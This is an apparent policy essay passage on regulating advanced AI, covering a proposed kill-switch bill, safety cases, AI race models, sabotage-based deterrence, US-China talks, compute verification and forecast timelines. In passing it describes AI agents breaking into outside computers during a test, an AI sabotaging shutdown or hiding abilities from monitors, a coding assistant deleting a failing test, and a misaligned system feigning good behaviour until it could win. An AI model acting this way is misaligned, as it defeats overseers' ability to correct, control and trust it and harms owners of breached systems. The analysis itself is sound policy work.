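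The dissenting report is the best of these ideas, since people who have spent months on a model are badly placed to see its flaws. The main weakness is that OpenAI's leaders, who also answer for the company's success, decide whether a safety case is good enough. Auditors can inspect the documents but have no veto. The guidelines also do not set an acceptable level of risk, so two leaders could agree with everything in a safety case and still disagree about whether to proceed. Mowshowitz doubts that safety cases of this kind would be enough, but thinks they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

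By December OpenAI was asking for something similar across the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what would count as passing. Still, it is now closer to supporters of a moratorium on who must prove safety than to an administration that rules out mandatory licences. OpenAI and the moratorium's supporters disagree mainly about how strong the proof must be and who should judge it.

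### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would have no switch of their own and no access to the companies' servers.

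The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down or hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Because this last category has no minimum level of harm, read literally it includes a coding assistant that deletes a failed test to make its work look finished, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

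A company would have to obey an order as soon as practicable. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. A court could review the order later. Disobedience could cost up to $20 million a day. Under the bill, officials should also consider milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. Those measures would help with the danger in Thompson's model that people will put up with a harmful system because they cannot do without it.

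However, the Act would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The exception is sensible because safety researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and should not have to report a covered incident each time they succeed. But it should stop applying when an agent reaches a computer that is not part of the test. A lawyer could argue that it already does, but the drafters should make this explicit.

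The Act's second gap is that it covers only companies that sell access to a model and earn at least $500 million a year from it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The bill lets the secretary extend coverage to other companies and systems by regulation, but only Congress could change the exception for testing.

These proposals differ most in who has to prove what, and when.

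| Proposal | Who must show what | When | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The government, that an incident has occurred | Afterwards | Officials cannot order a shutdown |
| Frontier Act | A very large developer, to the assessor it hires, that its safeguards are adequate | At regular intervals | The assessor reports this but cannot stop the model |
| OpenAI's guidelines | The training team, to the company's leaders, that the run is safe enough | Before and during training | Any of the leaders can veto the run |
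| Future of Life Institute's Statement | Those who want to build superintelligence, to scientists and the public, that it is safe and controllable | Before anyone builds it | The prohibition stays in force |

An emergency power to shut down AI systems is worth having for failures that people can survive, and in those cases it makes sense to require the government to justify its order. But this power should not be the main safeguard against a superintelligence, because an order issued after an incident works only if the system can still be shut down.

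### Alexandr Wang's doubts

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, published an essay on X that began "Superintelligence is arriving." TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as writing that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a system a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. Heads of AI companies have often warned of danger, but usually add that they can manage it with enough care. Wang called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve.

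Wang argues that AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people and lacks only practical knowledge and the chance to experiment. His main evidence is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic announced after working with Claude. According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, Wang considers AI research far less demanding than that problem and expects models to automate it. This inference is weaker than it sounds because AI has progressed fastest where results are easy to check. A computer can check each step of a proof, but it is harder to check whether a research programme is heading in the right direction.

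Wang's doubts about control do not depend on that inference. They concern self-improvement without constraints and a system with an enormous lead over people, so they leave room for slower progress towards something less extreme. In a follow-up post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and praised Mark Zuckerberg's call for companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers. Neither post proposes a law. The Free Press Journal notes that Wang does not say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave.

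Legislators can draw a stronger conclusion from the essay than he did. If nobody could control a system a thousand times more capable than people, no honest safety case for building one could succeed, and a law that required a safety case would in practice prohibit it. Developers could still build weaker systems they could show to be safe. If somebody outside the company judged the case, such a law would achieve much of what supporters of a ban want without relying on the unprovable claim that control will never be possible. Some politicians drew the simpler conclusion that superintelligence should be banned. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang the same day by calling again for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

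## What competition does to safety and to power

Some people who share Wang's doubts about control work towards superintelligence anyway, because they expect a competitor to build it if they stop. Researchers who have modelled this pressure mostly recommend fewer competitors or friendlier ones. But having fewer competitors would also leave fewer people in charge of whatever the winner builds.

### The winner-takes-all premise

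Policy articles often assume that only the first to build superintelligence will gain anything from it. The World Economic Forum article *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*, by the economist Wim Naudé, calls superintelligence "a winner-takes-all prize" because its inventor would own a technology that could dominate the world. Trump made much the same claim at the White House in September 2026 and repeated it to reporters after meeting Xi Jinping in November, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

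This is true only if the winner's lead lets it impose its will on everyone else before anyone catches up.

Leads in AI have not lasted long so far. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that every leading model since 2023 had been American, but that Chinese models had matched them after seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That is a short lead given China's disadvantage in hardware. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Second place has also been lucrative, as several companies earn billions from models that are not the best.

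An intelligence explosion could make the same seven-month lead far more valuable. In the earlier example, each round of research doubles the speed of AI researchers, and the first round takes 12 months. If every round needs the same amount of work, the leading developer will finish its fifth round with researchers 32 times as fast as at the start, while its rival's will be only twice as fast. If each round needs twice the work of the last, the rival's will be 16 times as fast by then, and the lead will hardly matter.

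The winner-takes-all premise is a prediction about how AI research will speed up, and the record since 2023 cannot settle whether it is right. Even a huge lead in research would be decisive only if the leader could turn it into military or economic power before its rivals stole the model or attacked the data centre.

### Two teams that undercut each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

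Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7, the other has 0.6, and both start with a safety level of 0.5. The stronger team leads by 0.2 to 0.1. The weaker team then cuts its safety to 0.39 and takes the lead with 0.21. The stronger team cuts to 0.48 and scores 0.22, so the weaker team cuts again, to 0.37. Each cut is small and makes sense to the team that makes it.

How far teams cut safety depends on a parameter called enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the weaker team has no reason to keep its safety level above zero. It then scores 0.6, and the stronger team can still win with a safety level of just under 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

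At an enmity of 0.5 they stop sooner. Once the stronger team is down to 0.2, the weaker team would have to go below 0.1 to overtake it. Winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.1 to the weaker team. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or exactly 0.1, so it gives up. In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities:

winner's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

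The formula partly supports the case for a large American lead, since a bigger gap lets the leader take more care. But the leader has to use up its lead on safety, whereas Frudd reports Bessent as saying that the United States "must stay ahead". Measures that widen the gap may also increase enmity. If export controls raised the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the winner's safety would remain at 0.2.

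Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk when nobody can choose how capable the teams are. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
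| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them increase the chance of disaster, and so does more information, which surprised the modellers. A team that can see a rival close behind knows that cutting safety may decide the race. If it knows nothing about its position, each cut adds only a small chance of winning, and it bears the added risk even if it would have won anyway.

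However, extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

The result about information is a problem for laws that require developers to publish what their AI systems can do. But the model leaves out binding promises between teams, and teams that hide everything from each other would find it hard to agree to take more care. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing whether companies follow safety rules while keeping their most advanced results confidential.

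The percentages should not be taken as forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between AI developers and safety does not always slow development. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers will lose customers and may have to stop work, as OpenAI did.

### A minimum safety level

Extending the same example shows what a law might achieve, although the original paper does not do this. Suppose enmity is 1 and a law requires both teams to maintain a safety level of at least 0.5. The weaker team can then score at most 0.1, so the stronger team can win with a safety level of just under 0.6. The chance of disaster falls from 90% to about 40%. A minimum of 0.9 would reduce it almost to zero.

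If the law applies only to the stronger team, that team can score at most 0.2. The weaker team then wins with a safety level of just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster is about 60%.

In this case, restraint by one side still makes a disaster less likely, which supporters of a national ban could cite, but it also lets the rival win. If a government considered the rival's victory no better than a disaster, restraint would cut its chance of a good outcome from 10% to zero, so it would refuse to hold back. It might accept a law that bound both sides, because that would raise that chance to 60%.

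### Naudé and Dimitri's second prize

Naudé and the economist Nicola Dimitri studied who would enter such a race. They modeled it as an all-pay contest, in which everyone pays to compete but only the winner gets anything back. In a column for GlobalDev, a development economics blog, they report that only the most competitive teams take part, because research is expensive and success unlikely. They conclude that there will probably never be very many teams.

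That conclusion has held up reasonably well, since few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. But the World Economic Forum article also found that very few groups, if any, were investing in superintelligence, and several large companies now say openly that they are doing so.

The article recommends three measures. Governments could attach safety conditions to the AI they buy. They could offer to buy a system that falls slightly short of superintelligence, which would create a second prize and make the race less intense. They could also tax the winner according to how unfriendly its system was, with a top rate so high that the state would in effect own it.

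Procurement conditions are the most practical of these, at least while governments are important customers. The tax on unfriendly superintelligence would come too late, because the system would have to exist before anyone could tax it, and by then its owner or the system itself might be able to refuse to pay. The tax would also deter only companies that the government can tax.

The second prize might increase the danger by drawing more teams into the race. Suppose entering costs 20 and a team has a 10% chance of winning a first prize worth 100. Its expected winnings are 10, so it stays out. If there is also a second prize worth 50, which the team has a 40% chance of winning, its expected winnings rise to 30, so it enters. The GlobalDev column acknowledges part of this problem, saying that an intermediate prize would make the invention of AGI more likely and public control "even more urgent".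 The market already offers a large second prize to any company with a good model, and competition has not noticeably eased.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Wang has also proposed a way for rival governments to restrain each other. In 2025, before he joined Meta, he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argue that no great power would let another gain permanent dominance through AI, and that rivals would sabotage any project that came close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the world fairly well.

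A government could start by spying on a rival's project. It could then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run, launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps in advance, so that a limited attack does not look like the start of a war. They also want governments to build data centres away from cities. They would combine deterrence with investment in domestic chip-making and controls that keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

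The threat of sabotage is attractive as a safeguard because it doesn't require governments to trust each other. In the race model, winning is worth less if a rival will sabotage the winning AI system before anyone can use it. A government that feared sabotage would also have a reason to admit inspectors, who could confirm that it was not seeking dominance.

However, this kind of deterrence is much harder than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to attack first, based on a guess about what a computer program was about to become. AI improves gradually, so no obvious event would mark the moment to act. Governments might also miss a leap that came from a better algorithm rather than a bigger data centre.

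Sabotage may not achieve much either, because a company can keep copies of its model in several places and resume work elsewhere. The greatest danger is escalation. Suppose a government believes that bombing a data centre carries a 10% risk of nuclear war, and that losing the race would be half as bad as such a war. If the bombing is certain to stop the project, it is worthwhile only if the government is more than 20% sure that the project would otherwise succeed:

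10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%

If bombing works only half the time, the certainty needed to justify a strike rises to 40%. A government that is rarely that sure can make only a weak threat, and its rivals will know that. Another government might strike on much thinner evidence because it thought the risk of war was small. MAIM would also do nothing about a system that escaped before either government thought it was dangerous.

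### What the United States and China have agreed

An accident with AI agents could look much like sabotage. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that it was not an attack if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal. The clearest result of the talks between the two countries partly answers this question.

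Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China had confirmed the two governments would hold a formal dialogue. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration. The talks took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September.

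After the visit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On these points, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is almost identical to the White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" throughout and the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use "Super Intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's list of eight understandings does not include that agreement.

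Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the pledge.

| Subject | What the United States has said | What China has said |
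|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Announced in writing | Announced in writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Announced in writing | Announced in writing |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent described an agreement on television | Xi called for AI always to remain under human control |
| Regulation | Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" | Xi called for coordination against safety risks |

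Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes Xi's remarks from the state news agency Xinhua. The remarks are compatible with Bessent's account but do not commit China's armed forces to anything specific. Bessent described the pledge in two ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and then that no major military operation should start without human involvement. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would break the first rule but not the second.

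*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Human involvement may mean very little in practice, since a commander with ten seconds to approve a strike is hardly in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make.

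The incident channel also lacks detail. The Straits Times quotes investor Stephen Wu asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Before the summit, Bessent had said that the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Sharing this would be useful because each country is exposed to the other's mistakes, and a better safety test does not reveal how to build a better model.

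None of these agreements restricts what either country may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and China objected. At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But a working channel could lower the risk that an accident starts a war, and regular meetings might reduce enmity a little. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

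### What inspectors could check

A treaty limiting development would have to let each country check that the other was obeying it. Inspectors would need to know who has advanced chips, which data centres contain them and what the chips are doing.

Counting new chips is the easiest part, because so few factories can make them. Governments could register each chip at the factory and require its owner to report every sale. They could also help verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal from a trusted computer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count, and some have probably gone missing. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions an American investigation into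 possible smuggling.

Whether inspectors could find a secret data centre depends on the size of the training run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. If a leading model of late 2026 takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations, as the trend since GPT-4 suggests, a developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need well over a million of these chips:

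4 × 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 1.16 million

They would use about 1.6 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, and nobody could hide that from satellites or grid operators. But MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s could do that in a month on 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on today's largest runs, but a limit as strict as MIRI's would depend on tracking the chips.

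Inspectors at a known data centre would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a kind of fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would later show inspectors a record of its training, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of that training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If one chip in 100 had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such chip about 95% of the time.

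No country has tried this on the scale a treaty would need. A developer would worry that inspectors might steal its model, and a government would worry even more. The method also reveals nothing about undeclared chips. Research is even harder to inspect, because an idea for a more efficient algorithm can fit on a few sheets of paper.

Detection also has to leave enough time for a response. A country with a million H100s could expel the inspectors and then complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about a month. Other governments would have only those few weeks to persuade it to stop. A strict treaty would therefore have to limit how many chips each country keeps, or put the chips where no single country could quickly take control of them.

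Checking compliance with a limit on large training runs looks feasible if governments start tracking chips well before they need to. A ban on all progress towards superintelligence would be far harder to verify.

### Who controls those who control AI

Even a successful treaty might leave two governments and a few companies in control of advanced AI. Carvalho thinks people who worry only about controlling AI overlook the old political question of who controls the people who control it. He writes that rule by an AI oligarchy "may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

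AI could concentrate power more than earlier machines did because one system can do many kinds of mental work and a company can sell it worldwide. Epoch AI's estimate that rivals catch up in seven months is fairly reassuring about the danger from dominant companies for now. Carvalho's other concerns do not depend on how quickly rivals catch up, since ten competing companies could make workers and soldiers as unnecessary as one could. People who expect to lose to AI might also stop learning difficult skills and become more dependent on it.

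Armstrong and colleagues say the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge, but Carvalho wants competition policy to prevent that kind of concentration. Both are right about the danger they consider. A single laboratory would have no rival to race against, but nobody would check its owners, and a mistake in its methods would affect every advanced system.

Companies could instead remain separate and agree to slow down together, as Amodei proposes. This is risky under American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. Acting for the sake of safety may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering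 would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem.

That suspicion has a sound basis. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could similarly become an agreement to delay safety work or keep prices high, and outsiders might not be able to tell.

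Antitrust law still leaves companies several options. Each can slow down on its own. Together, they can lobby for a law, and they can usually share safety research if they do not use it as a cover for dividing the market. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can also authorise companies to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and companies that follow these agreements have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

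Congress could write a narrower exemption for AI safety. It could cover agreements on training-run limits and testing standards, but not on prices or customers. Companies could be required to publish their agreements, and the exemption could expire unless officials renewed it. This would remove an obstacle to Amodei's second step, but it would still depend on companies choosing to agree and would not bind any that refused.

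A statutory minimum for safety avoids that problem. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other, so antitrust law is not an obstacle. They also remain independent competitors, as Carvalho would want. But officials have to decide what the minimum should be and check that every company meets it.

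## When to regulate

Officials need to know what makes AI dangerous before they can set a minimum level of safety, and they learn more about that as companies build more capable systems. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

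Legislators have regulated both too early and too late. In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one. The rule was meant for heavy steam engines, but it also covered the first cars, and Parliament did not exempt them until 1896. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and public health experts warned about it within two years, but the US government did not ban it completely from road use until 1996.

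People survived 70 years of leaded petrol, but they might not get a second chance with a superintelligence. The industry also gets harder to restrain as it grows. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so a law that held back its best model would now cost public shareholders money. Karpf argues that regulation shapes what companies find profitable. Shaping this is presumably easiest before investors have paid for a different plan.

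How long legislators can afford to wait depends on when dangerous systems will arrive, and forecasts of that differ by more than 20 years.

### What the forecasts measure

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. The table compares forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Metaculus (a website where anyone can post forecasts), and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction).

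| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test, a school maths exam and a video game | August 2028 |
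| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour conversation and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project's first milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, covers a single occupation, so a company could reach it while AI was still a poor teacher or lawyer. The Institute's definition of AGI covers every desk job. But the project's second milestone is at least as demanding as the Institute's definition, and the project gives it a roughly even chance of being reached before 2028. Most of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from a real disagreement about the speed of progress.

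The Institute's 2050 also needs careful reading. Its median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if it does. Combining the two gives a rough chance of AGI by 2050:

80% × 50% = 40%

These experts therefore put the date by which AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050. But a panel with a median of 2050 usually gives some probability to much earlier dates, and legislators have to plan for those too.

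The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025 its model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Early in 2026 the project graded *AI 2027* and concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace. A critic objected on the blog Second Thoughts that this grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that by the project's own estimate the productivity boost from AI was only 17% of what the story had predicted. The project replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

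By November the project thought events were ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts events five months ahead of the scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given this less than a 4% chance. Lifland's median date for the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

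Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November after an 11-week review of the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

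METR acknowledged weaknesses in this estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and the comparison is based on progress from 2023 to 2025, which may have been unusually slow. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

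This is good evidence that research at one company has sped up, but much weaker evidence about what will happen in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He sensibly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

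### How far AI could advance while a bill is pending

METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Over the long run this length has doubled about every seven months, or 210 days according to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses recent doubling times of four to four and a half months. If a statute takes two years from proposal to enforcement, task length grows in the meantime by:

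2^(24/4) = 64 times, if it doubles every four months

2^(24/7) ≈ 11 times, if it doubles every seven months

If AI systems could do 12-hour tasks when the bill was introduced, then by the time officials enforced the law, they could do tasks that take about three weeks of full-time work on the slower trend, or about 19 weeks on the faster one. Rules written for an assistant that needs new instructions every day would then apply to a system that could run a project for weeks or months.

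Two years is also optimistic. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered.

Neither trend is reliable enough to use as a timetable, because the measurements themselves are uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would take to do them. Its top is more than 12 times its bottom, so uncertainty about the starting point matters more than the choice between the two doubling times, which changes the result only sixfold.

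Progress on tests may also overstate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses figures OpenAI published about its own research. The length of real tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Real work is messier than a test that a computer can mark. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures. His evidence and METR's therefore mostly concern different companies, and both could be right.

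The trend could also become steeper as AI does more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the review and has little confidence in this conclusion. Such predictions can fail quickly. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best model to handle tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

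An AI's ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into danger either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know what task length an AI would have to handle for a company to replace its programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Legislators therefore cannot predict when AI will become dangerous simply by extrapolating the trend in task length.

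### Two economists' answers

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether uncertainty of this kind is a reason to slow down.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) argues for slower adoption of such technologies. In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but nobody knows at first whether it can cause a disaster. The harm from a disaster would be proportional to the new technology's productivity at the time, and some of the industries that had adopted it could not switch back to the old one. The longer the new technology goes without a disaster, the more confident people can be that it is safe.

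Waiting gives people evidence about whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that it is, and that a dangerous technology would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster each year. After three years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after five years to about 4%. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up. If the possible harm is large enough, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Companies bear only part of that damage, so without regulation they adopt the technology too quickly.

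Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell reach the opposite result in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They assume that the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on the level of technology and on how much people spend on safety. Faster progress shortens the time the world spends at each dangerous level. It also makes people richer. Much as in Jones's model, richer people value extra consumption less and their future more, so they are willing to spend more on protection. The yearly risk rises at first and then falls.

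Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 10 years and the total risk is under 10%. Acceleration could therefore raise the risk in the next few years and still lower the risk that a catastrophe ever happens. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that this argument fails if policy is bad enough, or if acceleration itself adds enough danger.

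The two models differ mainly in how time affects risk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn more over time, and those who adopt the technology too early may be stuck with the harm. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's, people face more risk the longer they stay at a dangerous level of technology, and they get safer by becoming richer and more advanced. Superintelligence could involve both kinds of risk. Building it may be dangerous, but delay leaves people exposed for longer to pandemics or nuclear war that it might help prevent.

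Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and research halves that risk every five years. Other dangers, which superintelligence would remove, carry a 1% risk each year. The total risk is then lowest, at just under 14%, if people wait about eight years. If research halves the risk only every 20 years, waiting does not help, because other dangers add more risk than research removes.

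For a regulator, the most important question is therefore how quickly safety research would progress during a delay. If a misaligned system would behave well until it could win, years without an incident provide little evidence that it is safe, and the 20% in the first example would barely fall. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting then depends on researchers using the time to learn about the systems in other ways. A moratorium that stopped researchers from studying advanced models could make the same argument support Aschenbrenner and Trammell's position instead.

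### Laws that wait for an event

A legislature that does not know when advanced AI will become dangerous can pass a law now that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefits when their unemployment rate passes a set level, so Congress does not have to notice each recession and vote again. This works because government statisticians publish the rate and employers cannot change the formula.

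Anthropic has privately tried something like this for AI. The threshold it set itself is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Reaching the threshold does not oblige it to stop.

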